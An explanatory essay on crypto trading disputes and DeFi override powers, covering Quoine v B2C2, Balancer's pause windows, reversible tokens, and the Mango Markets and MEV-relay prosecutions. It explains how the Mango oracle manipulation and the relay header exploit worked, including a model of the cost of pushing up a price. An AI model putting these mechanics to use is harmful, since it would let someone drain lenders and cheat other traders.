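Apart from prosecutions for fraud, the law has two main ways to undo a result that one side never agreed to. One is the doctrine of unilateral mistake, which applies when only one party is mistaken. The Singapore Court of Appeal explained its two forms in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a dispute over contracts made by two programs. At common law, a contract is void, as if it had never existed, when one party was wrong about a fundamental term and the other actually knew it. In equity, a more flexible body of rules, the party who gained need not have actually known if a reasonable person would have, but must have acted unconscionably. The contract is then voidable, which means that it stands until someone has it set aside, and a court can refuse to set it aside to protect an innocent third party.

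At common law, a mistake about anything other than the terms of a contract does not release the party who made it. In *Smith v Hughes*, an English case of 1871, a racehorse trainer bought new oats believing they were old. If he was wrong only about the oats, he had to take them, even if the farmer had noticed his error. He could refuse them only if the farmer knew that he thought the contract itself promised old oats.

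The other route is unjust enrichment, which requires people to return a benefit they received at someone else's expense and have no good reason to keep. A valid contract is normally a good reason to keep it, so a claimant has to get rid of the contract first.

When a company credits the wrong amount by mistake, no contract prevents the credit from being reversed. In February 2026 the South Korean exchange Bithumb mistakenly credited users with 620,000 bitcoin during a promotion. According to Asia Business Daily's *Bitcoin Cashed Out in a Rush After Error*, the advertised prizes were between 2,000 and 50,000 won, at most a few tens of dollars, so the winners could have recognised the error. In August a Seoul court ordered one user to return the proceeds of selling the coins, which was Bithumb's second win in four such lawsuits, according to The Block's *Bithumb wins lawsuit over proceeds from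 620,000 BTC fat-finger error* (2026).

### How two programs traded at 250 times the market price

*Quoine v B2C2* was much harder, because the money moved under contracts that both sides' programs had made as designed. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was also its main market-maker, a trader that constantly offers to buy and sell so that others can find a price. Its Quoter program used prices from other exchanges to place orders. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to Quoter, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The alert for this kind of failure was off, so nobody received a warning.

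Over the next six days, traders used up most of the remaining orders. Quoine had lent ether to two customers, the firm Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, and its software continually estimated their cost of buying it back at the prices on offer. With hardly any offers left, the estimates were so high that the software classed both customers as unable to repay. On the night of 19 April, it began automatically buying ether for them at the best price available.

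B2C2, an English trading firm, also used a program on the exchange. The program calculated its prices from the 20 best orders there and needed at least one order to run. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, had therefore given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, although the market price was about 0.04. As the cheaper offers ran out, Quoine's software bought about 309 ether from B2C2 for 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades. At the market price, that ether would have cost about 12 bitcoin. The software spent about 3,000 of the bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, though Pulsar had only about 13.5.

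At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Pulsar strongly urged Quoine to cancel the trades, and Quoine did so that day and moved the coins back. B2C2 then sued Quoine.

### Why Quoine was in the wrong

The Singapore International Commercial Court (2019) ruled for B2C2, and four of the five judges on appeal agreed that Quoine had broken its contract. Under Quoine's terms of use, a filled order was "irreversible", with no exception for Quoine.

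Quoine relied on a page of risk warnings, posted on its website four weeks before the trades, which said it might cancel a transaction at an "aberrant value". The judges held that the page had never become part of the contract because Quoine had not alerted users to any change. The majority added that the warning covered prices the exchange's system had got wrong, whereas here the system had correctly matched the orders it received. The court also could not read an unwritten power to cancel into a contract that ruled cancellation out. Quoine's chief technical officer wanted to testify that Nasdaq, Coinbase and other exchanges could cancel clearly erroneous trades. The trial judge excluded this evidence as irrelevant because the agreements cited expressly allowed such cancellations and Quoine's did not.

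The remaining argument was mistake. Pulsar had never expected to trade at such a price, but the majority on appeal held that its mistake was about the circumstances, like the racehorse trainer's belief about the oats. Pulsar had assumed that the exchange would work properly, and this assumption was not a term of its contract with B2C2.

The majority also considered what would follow if the mistake did count. No human knew about the trades until they were over, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge mattered. Because both programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output, the judges looked to the people who had written them. They asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the offer, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that. Anything the programmer or the program's operator learned before the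 trade would also count.

For example, one programmer might enter a price of 10 to keep a program running when there are no orders to copy. Another might enter the same price to catch a trader whose system has broken down. The two programs would make identical trades, but only the second programmer's contracts would be at risk. The judges placed Boonen with the first. They accepted that he had been opportunistic but found nothing sinister in his conduct, and he had not known about the fault at Quoine. The unjust enrichment claim also failed, because B2C2 had received the bitcoin under valid contracts.

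### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, agreed that Quoine's terms gave it no power to cancel, but he would have let the reversal stand on the ground of mistake in equity. He objected that the majority's test requires a programmer to foresee the error and ignores the state of the market at the time of the trade, which is usually the best evidence that something has gone wrong. He would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew what was happening could have attributed it to anything except a major error. Boonen's email showed that he had immediately recognized it as one.

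The majority called this kind of test artificial because the parties had chosen to trade through programs without knowing what contracts would result. A judge who imagined a person doing a final review of each trade would give the parties a protection they had not agreed on.

Mance's test fits better with the idea that people use an algorithm for a purpose. He also wanted the trades to be voidable, so that a court could protect anyone who had bought the bitcoin in good faith. But his test sets no threshold for how far a price must be from normal. A price 250 times the market rate is obviously an error, but a price 30% away from the market during a panic might be an error or a result of the panic.

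The majority's test is harsh on victims of accidents but may help victims of deliberate exploits. Whoever wrote the program that drained The DAO designed it to exploit the flaw, and could hardly deny knowing the flaw was there. The investors might even argue that their mistake was about the terms, since the code was the terms and they thought it let each holder withdraw a share only once. A court could answer that they had agreed to the code with all its flaws.

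After the ruling, supporters of the second position cannot assume that whoever is able to undo an unwanted result is also entitled to. Quoine controlled the accounts and had a sympathetic reason for acting, but its reversal was itself the breach of contract. Another exchange, Bybit, did better because it acted on terms already in place. It froze the account of a user who had received Tether, a digital currency, by mistake, and recovered part of the Tether. According to Asia Business Daily's *Erroneous Payment of Tether Worth 20.2 Billion Won*, the user argued that these measures were invalid under a Korean law on standard terms. Bybit's lawyers, quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Erroneous USDT Payment Worth 20.2 Billion Won*, say that the court upheld both the measures and her duty to repay.

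### Unknown intentions, sore losers and accepted risk

Courts rarely need to know what the parties to a contract actually intended. They ask what a reasonable person would have understood from the words and the setting, and the reasonable coder test extends that method to programs. Critics of this position object that nobody can prove what thousands of anonymous token buyers intended, but the test is enough without that proof in a case as plain as The DAO's. In a complicated market, though, two competent coders could disagree about what the designers meant to allow.

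People who lose money will be tempted to call the loss a mistake, so the legal tests are strict. Claimants who only misjudged the market will fail, and Quoine lost even though its opponent had recognised the breakdown at once. Delay is the greater problem. Almost three years passed between the trades and the appeal judgment, which still left the damages undecided. Traders need to know immediately whether they own what they have bought, so a rule that courts apply correctly but slowly is not much use to them.

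The objection that professional users accepted the risk is stronger, and it persuaded the majority in *Quoine*. Even so, the Singapore Court of Appeal described the parties as content with what the algorithms did "at least as long as" they stayed within their programmed parameters. Mance thought that traders accept some risks from computers, but not the risk of being held to a contract that anyone would recognise as the product of a breakdown. Accepting that a loss may happen is also different from agreeing that whoever causes it deliberately may keep the proceeds. The DAO's buyers had read, or could have read, a warning about unforeseen attacks, which is better evidence that they accepted the risk of loss than that they agreed to let an attacker keep the proceeds.

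Exploiters accept risks too. Grimmelmann quotes the legal scholar Adam Kolber, who pointed out that anyone who agrees to follow a blockchain's code in the broad sense also agrees to the possibility of a hard fork. On that view, The DAO's attacker had no more right to a chain without forks than the investors had to a program without bugs. B2C2's position was different because Quoine had promised it in writing that filled orders were irreversible.

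## The case for limited override powers announced in advance

Quoine lost in court because its terms had no exception, whereas other exchanges had reserved the right to cancel clearly erroneous trades. People who hold the middle position want every system that binds its users to include such exceptions, written down before anyone joins.

An override power is a standing ability to pause, freeze or reverse results. To limit it, designers have to settle who holds it, what event allows its use, how much it can affect and for how long. For example, the rules of a lending service might say that a council of seven may stop trading for up to three weeks if it sees signs of an attack. A depositor can read that rule and decide whether to accept it, whereas the DAO's investors and its attacker could only guess what Ethereum's miners and developers would do.

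### Exceptions that cost something to use

Economists worked out much of the theory of such exceptions while studying central banks. A government wants people to expect low inflation. Once they have agreed to wages on that basis, the government is tempted to let prices rise faster, which briefly raises employment. People foresee this and ask for higher wages, so the policy causes inflation without raising employment. One remedy for this problem, called time inconsistency, is to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. Average inflation falls, but the banker does too little in a deep recession.

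Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, added an option for the government to dismiss the banker at some loss to itself. Suppose that loss is 10, and the banker's strictness causes a loss of 3 in a mild recession and 30 in a severe one. The government will tolerate the loss of 3, but would dismiss the banker to avoid the loss of 30. The banker can predict this and gives way before being dismissed. The rule therefore holds except in extreme cases, even though nobody listed those cases in advance.

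The political penalty for dismissing the banker has to be large enough to stop the government from overruling the banker in every mild recession, but not so large that the government never does. In a later article, Lohmann complained that some economists assumed an infinite penalty for overriding a monetary institution and others assumed none. In Lohmann's own theory, the penalty is somewhere in between and comes from the audience, meaning the people who will punish an override if they think it broke a promise.

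This makes an escape clause less predictable than it looks, because expectations also affect how much is lost without an override. Suppose an override costs 10 and the loss from an exploit would be 8, so nobody overrides. If depositors expect an override, they put in more money, the loss grows to 15, and overriding becomes worthwhile. The same rule can produce either outcome, depending on what depositors expected.

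### How much freedom to leave

A cost discourages careless use of a power, but the designers must still decide how much its holder may do. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied a similar choice. A saver divides an amount of money y between spending now, c, and spending later, k. Beforehand, the saver values the outcome at

θU(c) + W(k),

where U and W measure the satisfaction from spending and θ is a need, such as an illness, that only becomes known when the time comes. At that point the present is tempting, and the saver maximises θU(c) + βW(k) instead, with β below 1. If outsiders could verify θ, the saver could sign a contract that named the right spending for each level of need. But only the saver observes θ, so any rule that allows for real needs also gives in to some temptation.

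Suppose the saver has 100, U and W are logarithms, β is 0.8, and θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. The ideal is to spend 100θ/(θ + 1), but the saver will want to spend 100θ/(θ + 0.8), which is 38 instead of 33 when the need is smallest and 65 instead of 60 when it is greatest. The best rule caps spending at about 56 and allows any amount below that. Spending more than 60 is never ideal, so allowing it has no benefit. The cap is lower than 60 because a saver with a moderate need would also use the extra room. With a stronger temptation, β = 0.5, the best rule would fix spending at 50 whatever the need.

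Amador and colleagues proved that a cap on present spending, or equivalently a minimum level of saving, is the best rule if the distribution of needs meets a certain condition. In *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, Ambrus and Egorov corrected two of those results and showed that the best arrangement sometimes also makes people waste money when they choose the option meant for the greatest need, which is another way of attaching a cost to the exception.

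The holder of an override power is in a similar position to the saver. During an exploit, the holder learns things that nobody could have written into a rule, but also faces pressure from victims to intervene as much as possible. The theory suggests letting the holder choose freely up to a fixed limit, such as a number of days or a list of contracts. The stronger the pressure, the tighter the limit should be. Where a program can verify the emergency, the holder needs no discretion.

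### Who can act, and on how much

Elem and Talmon sorted real override powers by their scope and by who can use them. Their grid has five levels of scope, from a whole network down to a single account, and three kinds of authority. The examples selected here come from blockchains, DeFi services and companies that issue tokens.

| Scope | A few keyholders | A council with a mandate | A public vote |
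|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | BNB Chain's halt (2022) | Poly Network's coordinated response (2021) | The DAO fork (2016) |
| One asset | Tether's blocking of wallets | Curve's power to stop issuing its token | Yearn's destruction of stolen tokens |
| One application | Beanstalk's shutdown (2022) | Aave's guardians, who can pause it | MakerDAO's emergency shutdown, since retired |
| One function | Compound's price-feed pauses (2021) | Liqwid's market pause (2025) | MakerDAO's pause of swaps for the digital dollar USDC (2023) |
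| One account | Ronin's freeze of its attacker | StakeWise's recovery of stolen tokens (2025) | VeChain's blocklist (2019) |

A narrow power affects fewer bystanders but needs better evidence about whom to target. A few keyholders can act faster than a council, and a council can act faster than thousands of voters, but users have to trust the keyholders more.

Some powers are hard to place in the grid. The exchange Bybit listed VeChain among networks with hidden powers to freeze funds. VeChain replied that its users had voted for the blocklist after a theft and that no single keyholder controlled it. Both describe the same ability to block an account and differ only about who authorised it.

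### The expected cost of a power

Elem and Talmon also give a formula for choosing among these arrangements. For an arrangement m and possible attacks h, it is

ExpectedCost(m) = CentralizationCost(m) + Σₕ Pr[h] × (Time(m) × DamageRate(h) + BlastRate(m)).

CentralizationCost is the cost of the power even if nobody ever uses it, because people pay less for a system that somebody can interfere with. To calculate it, Elem and Talmon multiply the system's market value by a discount for that kind of power and by (1 − s), where s is the community's average attitude on a scale from −1 to 1. Pr[h] is the probability of the attack, Time is how long the power's holder takes to stop it, and DamageRate is how fast money leaves until then. BlastRate is the harm to bystanders when the holder acts, and it enters the formula once, however long a pause lasts.

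In an invented example, an application holds $100 million, its tokens are worth $200 million in total, and its users are neutral about overrides, so s = 0. The discount is 1.5% for keyholders, 0.5% for a council and 0.25% for a public vote, which makes the standing costs $3 million, $1 million and $0.5 million. An attack drains $1 million a minute. Keyholders stop it in 30 minutes, a council in 75 minutes and a vote in a week. Acting costs bystanders $1 million in each case, because all three would pause the same application.

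A week has 10,080 minutes, so the formula as written gives a loss of about $10 billion for the vote, from an application that holds $100 million. The loss needs a cap at the funds held. With the cap, an attack costs $31 million under keyholders, $76 million under a council and $101 million under a vote, including the harm to bystanders. The expected costs, in millions of dollars, are then:

| Chance of an attack | Keyholders | Council | Public vote |
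|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.31 | 1.76 | 1.51 |
| 3% | 3.93 | 3.28 | 3.53 |
| 10% | 6.10 | 8.60 | 10.60 |

The vote is cheapest when the chance of an attack is below 2%, the council between 2% and about 4.4%, and the keyholders above that. Without the cap, the vote would cost about $101 million even at a 1% chance of an attack, making it the most expensive of the three.

The speed of the attack matters as much as its probability. If money left at $10 million a minute, the application would be empty after ten minutes, before anyone could act. All three arrangements would lose the same amount, and the vote would be cheapest at every probability because it has the lowest standing cost. Attacks can be this fast in practice, since some use a flash loan, which the borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. Elem and Talmon recommend keyholders or a council against such attacks, but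 even keyholders who need half an hour to act can protect only what the first transaction left behind.

The formula also uses the same probability of attack for every arrangement. Keys are worth stealing, so keyholders add a risk that a vote does not. In the example, keyholders have a $2.5 million advantage over the council at a 10% chance of attack, but an extra 2.5% chance that thieves use the keys to take the whole $100 million would cancel it. In a similar theft in October 2024, attackers compromised the hardware wallets of developers at the lending service Radiant Capital and took about $50 million. Its council paused the service on three networks within two hours and later removed the compromised signers. Attackers may also choose different targets, or move faster, once they know somebody can freeze the proceeds.

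Another weakness is that the standing cost is a one-time fall in market value, while the chance of an attack depends on the period chosen. If the 3% in the table is a yearly figure, the monthly one is about 0.25%. Using the monthly figure without changing the standing cost would make the public vote look best. Elem and Talmon advise treating the centralisation and bystander costs as tools for structured thinking, because designers cannot measure them with confidence. The formula is most useful for showing which assumption a choice depends on.

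### The record of 705 exploits

Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. They set aside 10 economic collapses, which account for $61.8 billion in losses, and 94 other cases in which no override could have helped, such as phishing. That left 601 incidents, with losses of $9.6 billion, in which somebody with the right power could have intervened. Somebody did in 130 of them, about a fifth of the incidents but more than three quarters of the losses, so people mostly intervened in large cases.

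Elem and Talmon could verify the timing, authority and result of 52 interventions. They scored each one on how well it contained the loss, then averaged the scores.

| Authority | Cases | Time to contain the attack | Average success | Value protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyholders | 38 | About 30 minutes (median) | 38.0% | $0.55 billion |
| Council | 9 | About 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% | $0.88 billion |
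| Public vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% | $0.17 billion |

The times are in the expected order, and the slower decisions had higher success rates. This doesn't show that slow decisions work better, because the 87.8% is the average of five very different cases, which scored 100%, 73%, 100%, 66% and 100%. One is the DAO fork, where a waiting period had already trapped the ether. In two others, on the blockchains Gnosis and Sui, operators had frozen stolen money before anyone voted. Another was MakerDAO's response when USDC fell below a dollar, which wasn't an exploit. Elem and Talmon acknowledge that the group is small and mixed, and that its success reflects recovering money more than stopping an attack.

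A vote can evidently decide what happens to money that cannot move. The comparison between keyholders and councils is more relevant to stopping an attack. Elem and Talmon call a council the "sweet spot", but there are only nine council cases, so one result can shift their average by as much as 11 points. Keyholders also handle more of the routine incidents, so the two groups didn't face the same attacks.

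The data on scope are somewhat more encouraging for limited powers. Interventions aimed at an account or a single function had an average success of 43.5%, compared with 40.4% for those that stopped a whole application or network, and their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 114. The data show no sign that narrow powers work worse, though the differences are too small to prove that they work better.

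Elem and Talmon write that losses follow a power law, a distribution in which a few enormous events dominate, citing a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with p < 0.001. But the test starts from the assumption that the data follow the proposed distribution, so a low p-value ordinarily counts against it. They also observe that fewer than 50 incidents caused about 80% of the losses. This doesn't depend on the test, and it is enough to show that overrides matter most in rare, very large attacks.

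They also claim to have confirmed that a friendly community lowers an override power's cost of centralisation. They ran 271 forum and Twitter posts through VADER, a program that scores text mainly from a list of positive and negative words, and got an average of +0.028. VADER counts "stolen" as negative even in a post that thanks a team for freezing stolen funds. More importantly, they didn't measure the cost of centralisation independently of the score. Their formula multiplies that cost by (1 − s), where s is the score, so a higher score lowers the cost by definition.

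### Balancer's two kinds of pool

An exploit on 3 November 2025 produced better evidence about the value of a pause, because it hit two versions of Balancer, a DeFi exchange where users deposit assets in shared pools and earn fees when others trade against them. Balancer had promised in *Emergency Pause* that after three months nobody could pause the central contract or one common type of pool, and the system would become "unstoppable".

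Balancer's Composable Stable v5 pools could be paused only in the six months after the launch of the contract that created them, so a pool created late could be unprotected from its first day. In 2023 attackers exploited a different kind of Balancer pool. *Payload PR*, a 2024 proposal to Balancer's token holders, argued that a pause on all affected pools could have prevented every loss. It introduced version 6, with a four-year pause window, and gave an emergency group the power to pause. In January 2025 the security company Hypernative (2025) asked for authority to trigger the pause automatically when its software detected an attack.

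In November, attackers exploited a flaw in how Balancer's code rounded numbers during trades. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) puts the loss at more than $100 million across nine blockchains. According to Rekt's *Balancer*, Hypernative's controls triggered within 20 minutes of the first alert, and a minute later every version 6 pool that Balancer could pause was frozen. Nobody could pause the version 5 pools. ForkLog reported that the developers found version 5 suffered most of the damage and version 6 avoided extensive losses.

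This is close to a natural experiment, since the attack, the day and the flaw were the same but the pause windows differed. However, the older pools may have held more money, and the attackers may have started with them because they knew that nobody could pause them. A supporter of Hypernative's later proposal to guard Balancer's next version gave a partisan estimate that the pause had saved more than $19 million. Still, the version 5 pools had no comparable defence because the power to pause them had expired.

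Narrower powers had mixed results that day. The blockchain Sonic froze the suspected attacker's account within two hours, but 78.5% of the funds there were still lost. As Elem and Talmon explain, the freeze blocked direct transfers, but the attacker could still sign permissions for an unfrozen address to move the tokens. StakeWise, whose tokens were in some of the pools, recovered about $20 million after seven keyholders used a power in its contract to destroy stolen tokens in the attacker's wallet and issue replacements.

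Balancer had also agreed beforehand on terms for outsiders who break in to rescue funds. *Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, by Xeonus and 0xDanko, describes a reward of 10% of what a rescuer returns, up to $1 million, if the rescuer gives a legal name and passes sanctions checks. Outside rescuers returned about $3.9 million. Some on Arbitrum gave up their reward by not identifying themselves, and forum members objected that the identity checks would discourage help next time. The security firm Certora, working with Balancer, removed another $4.1 million from older pools that attackers had not yet reached. Nobody could pause those pools, so emptying them was the best defence left.

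### When a power should expire

Balancer had a good reason for letting its pause powers lapse. Its *Vault Constants (defined in code)* explains that the developers cannot know who will control the system's governance in several years, and that a permanent pause power would let a hostile group shut the system down. The 2024 proposal had warned that somebody might coerce the keyholders into pausing the pools and blocking anyone else from reopening them. But the developers also call their original three-month limit "hopelessly naive", because a serious flaw took more than two years to discover.

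Version 3 of Balancer has a four-year window in which its central contract can be paused. If the contract is paused when the window closes, the pause can last another six months, which leaves time to fix a flaw found on the last day. During a pause, users can still withdraw their share of a pool. The keyholders cannot prevent this, which limits what anyone would gain by coercing them.

A fixed date is a poor guide to whether code has become safe. Elem and Talmon recommend that an override power expire only after a security milestone, such as a mathematical verification of the code or a long period in which bug bounties have turned up no critical flaws. They also recommend that councils be subject to regular renewal. One problem with milestones is that the people who hold the power may also judge whether the system has reached them.

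Lido, a service that stakes ether on behalf of its users, had to replace its earlier emergency contracts every year because they expired. Lido's *CircuitBreaker* describes a permanent contract that lets a committee pause assigned parts of the system. The committee must send a signal at least once a year or lose its authority. It can pause each part only once, for a period set by token holders, and then needs a full vote to regain the power. It cannot move funds or end the pause.

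Lido set the pause at 21 days by adding up the time a proper decision could take: about ten days for two votes, four for a compulsory delay and seven for analysis. That gives voters just enough time to take over from the committee. The committee also loses the power after one use, so if it pauses over a minor problem, it cannot pause again for a serious one. This gives it a reason to wait, as the cost does in Lohmann's model.

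### Tokens with a period for disputes

A pause stops further losses but doesn't return what an attacker has already taken. *ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (Wang, Wang and Boneh, 2022) describes tokens whose transfers can be reversed for a short time, perhaps four days. The names refer to ERC-20, Ethereum's usual standard for interchangeable tokens, and ERC-721, its standard for unique ones.

A dispute begins when the victim identifies the transfer, links to evidence and puts up a stake. Software randomly picks a panel of perhaps twelve judges from a pool, and they decide within a day or two whether to freeze the tokens. If they refuse, the victim loses the stake. If they agree, both sides present evidence in a trial that may last weeks or months. The judges then either return the tokens to the victim or release them to whoever holds them. Judges receive the same pay whichever way they vote. For unique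 tokens, the code checks the date of the transfer, so even dishonest judges cannot order a reversal after the dispute period.

Freezing a unique token is simple because only one account holds it, but a thief can divide and spend interchangeable tokens before the judges act. The program therefore traces those tokens from account to account. Suppose a thief steals 100 tokens, sends 25 to Bob and 25 to Carol, and keeps 50. The program first freezes the 50 in the thief's account, then 25 each in Bob's and Carol's. If Bob has already passed his on, the program looks for them in the accounts he paid after the stolen tokens reached him.

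Now suppose Bob had 10 tokens of his own and received 10 stolen ones. He paid 10 to Dan and then 10 to Erin. Nobody can tell which of them received the stolen tokens, so the program freezes the most recent payment, Erin's. Dividing the freeze equally between them can leave some stolen tokens unfrozen, even though it looks fairer. Suppose instead that Bob started with nothing, received 10 stolen tokens, paid Dan 10, received another 10 stolen tokens and paid Erin 10. Only Erin can have received the later stolen tokens. If the program also assigned her half of the earlier ones, her share would be 15, but she holds only 10. It would freeze 5 of Dan's tokens and 10 of Erin's, and the victim would lose 5. Working backwards from the latest payment freezes all 20.

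The main drawback of this design is that Dan and Erin may be honest. A buyer who paid a fair price for a stolen unique token would lose it to the earlier owner. Traders who accept reversible tokens for ordinary ether would therefore wait until the dispute period had passed. Two reversible tokens could be swapped immediately, because if one side of the trade were reversed, the other trader could reclaim their token. Wang and colleagues therefore expect that once a few important tokens become reversible, others will be made reversible too, to avoid the delay.

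Bribery is another danger, so they propose keeping the panel's membership secret until it has voted. They say this makes bribery harder but not impossible. The buyer in the earlier example might also dispute an honest payment to the supplier. That risk would end after four days if the buyer made no claim, and a false claim would cost the buyer money.

These rules limit when and how judges can reverse a transfer, but they don't define theft. If someone steals a user's password and sends the tokens away, the judges' task is fairly easy. If a trader takes the same amount from a lending service by using its code exactly as written, the judges must decide whether the service had agreed to that result.

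## How courts have judged people who used code as written

American courts faced almost exactly this question in the case of Avraham Eisenberg, a trader in Puerto Rico. On 11 October 2022 he took about $110 million in cryptocurrency out of Mango Markets, a DeFi trading and lending service. He used the ordinary borrowing function, without stealing a password or altering any code. His collateral was a position whose price he had just raised about thirteenfold.

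### Borrowing $110 million against almost nothing

Mango offered perpetual futures, which are bets on a token's price that have no expiry date. When the price rises, the buyer gains what the seller loses. Users could borrow against these gains before receiving them, and an oracle valued the gains using prices from outside exchanges.

Eisenberg put about $5 million into each of two Mango accounts. He then used one account to sell the other more than 480 million futures on MNGO, Mango's own token, at about 3.8 cents each. No stranger would have sold him so many at that price, so he had to trade with himself. The trade by itself could not make him a profit, because one account would lose whatever the other made. But Mango's software treated the accounts as unrelated customers.

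He then bought MNGO tokens on the exchanges that supplied the oracle's prices. Few people traded the token, so a few million dollars pushed its price to around 50 cents in about half an hour. On paper, the buying account had gained

480 million × ($0.50 − $0.038) ≈ $222 million.

The selling account owed that sum but held only $5 million, which a price rise of little more than one cent was enough to wipe out. The rest of the gain was a debt that nobody would pay, but the software accepted it as collateral. Eisenberg borrowed against it several times and withdrew what he borrowed. Once he stopped buying, the price of MNGO fell back, and Mango's depositors were left with loans backed by almost nothing.

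A simple model shows why such an attack can be cheap. Suppose a pool holds x dollars and some tokens, and sets its price so that the product of the two quantities stays constant. Raising the price by a factor of k then costs x(√k − 1). With $1 million in the pool, a thirteenfold rise costs about $2.6 million, and the manipulator can recover part of this by selling the tokens back before others do. The gain on a position of N tokens bought at price p is Np(k − 1). The cost depends on the money in the outside market, while the gain depends on the size of the position, which Eisenberg could choose because he was on both sides of it. Lending services can defend themselves by limiting positions in thinly traded tokens, or by using an average price over several hours, which is more expensive to distort.

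The oracle accurately reported the prices at which people had bought and sold MNGO, which later made it difficult for prosecutors to say what Eisenberg had lied about.

### The vote on what he could keep

Holders of the MNGO token governed the service by voting. Eisenberg first proposed a settlement and voted for it with millions of tokens he had obtained in the exploit, but it failed. The holders then approved a second settlement, under which he returned about $67 million and kept about $47 million, and they promised not to pursue a criminal investigation. Eisenberg said publicly that he and his team had taken "legal open market actions, using the protocol as designed". TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* describes him as admitting the conduct and denying that it was illegal.

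The token holders could give up at most their own claims. They could not make promises for the US government, and federal agents arrested Eisenberg in December 2022.

### Conviction and acquittal

Prosecutors charged him with commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. Wire fraud means using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property through a material false statement or equivalent deception. A statement is material if it could influence the decision of the person or body it is addressed to.

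At trial in April 2024, the defence called the trades a "successful, legal trading strategy" that Mango had allowed. Prosecutors answered that "the more he pumped, the more he could steal", as reported in Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial*. The jury convicted him on all three counts.

On 23 May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned the whole verdict, for different reasons on different counts. He threw out the two commodities convictions because the charges had been brought in the wrong place. American prosecutors must try a crime in a district where some essential part of it happened, and they had not tied Eisenberg's trading closely enough to New York. They need to prove this only on the balance of probabilities, and judges rarely overturn a jury's verdict over venue, according to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025). The venue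 ruling did not clear Eisenberg of manipulation, and the Justice Department could still prosecute those two charges again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025).

Subramanian acquitted him of wire fraud, finding no evidence from which a jury could conclude that he had said anything false to Mango. Prosecutors had argued that he misrepresented the value of his collateral and implied that he would repay the loans. But Mango had no terms of use that forbade what he did, and its software calculated the collateral's value from real prices.

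The implied promise to repay is the better of the two arguments. Someone who orders a meal in a restaurant implies that they will pay for it, so a diner who never meant to pay can be guilty of fraud without saying anything false. Pressing a button marked "borrow" might imply a similar promise, but lenders in much of DeFi do not rely on one. They do not know who the borrower is, and they rely on being able to sell the collateral if the borrower never returns. Whether "borrow" means "I will repay" or "keep my collateral if I don't" depends on what users of the service understood, and Mango had written very little that would settle it.

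The government appealed, arguing in its December 2025 brief that the acquittal "would unsettle traditional understandings of fraud". DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports that the government also complained that the judge had "ignored critical evidence". The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, had still not decided the appeal in early 2026, when another defendant's lawyers were already relying on the acquittal.

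### A false signature that nobody checked

That defendant was James Peraire-Bueno, whom prosecutors had charged alongside his brother Anton. Both had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In April 2023 they took about $25 million from three traders on Ethereum in roughly 12 seconds.

The traders ran bots that make "sandwich" trades. Such a bot finds a pending order to buy a token, buys the token first, waits for that order to push up the price, and then sells. The brothers set a trap for these bots with eight orders to buy tokens that hardly anyone traded. In one example from the trial, a bot paid $2.3 million for Shiba Inu tokens worth $8.25, expecting to sell them a moment later, once the brothers' order had gone through (Chowdhary, 2026, *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*).

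The brothers also ran more than a dozen validators, the computers that propose and approve Ethereum's blocks. Most validators use a program called MEV-Boost, which lets specialists choose the order of transactions. A go-between called a relay holds the finished block and shows the validator only a summary, called a header. Once the validator commits to the block by signing the header, the relay releases the contents. A validator that could read the contents first might rearrange the transactions to benefit its operator.

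When Ethereum selected one of their validators to add a block, the brothers signed a header with two important fields set to zero. The relay did not check those fields and released the block's contents. The brothers could now see the bots' purchases and build a different block. They let the bots buy but replaced their own buy orders with sell orders, and so sold the bots tokens that nobody else wanted.

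Prosecutors called all of this deception. At a hearing in early 2026, described in DL News' *Court dispatch*, they argued that the bait orders were false promises, the signature was a trick, and the absence of terms of service was irrelevant. They also had better evidence of the designers' intentions than Eisenberg's prosecutors did. MEV-Boost was meant, according to its specifications, to stop validators from modifying blocks, and its makers fixed the bug within 24 hours. The defence replied that placing the bait orders involved no promise about the sequence of trades in a block.

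The judge, Jessica Clarke, asked whether "slashing", the penalty that Ethereum automatically imposes on a validator for signing improperly, worked like a rule. The brothers had incurred this penalty, and their lawyer said it was only a "disincentive". Slashing could resemble a parking fine, which means that the driver should not have parked there, or a parking charge, which is just the price of parking. The size of the penalty does not settle which. Each validator had a deposit of 32 ether, then worth about $60,000, so even losing all of it would hardly have mattered beside the $25 million at issue.

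The prosecution also argued that anyone who runs a validator implicitly promises to run it honestly. The think tank Coin Center opposed this theory in its *Amicus Brief in Support of Peraire-Bueno's Objections to "Honest Validator" Theory*. In another letter to the court, quoted by DL News, Coin Center called the prosecution an attempt to impose "a novel and alien code of conduct" on validators. If joining a network implied a promise to follow its specification, every profitable departure from it could become a crime.

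Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025 because the jury could not agree on a verdict. Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) describes a highly technical three-week trial and three days of deliberation. Prosecutors asked for a new trial as early as February 2026, but Clarke decided to rule first on the brothers' request for an acquittal.

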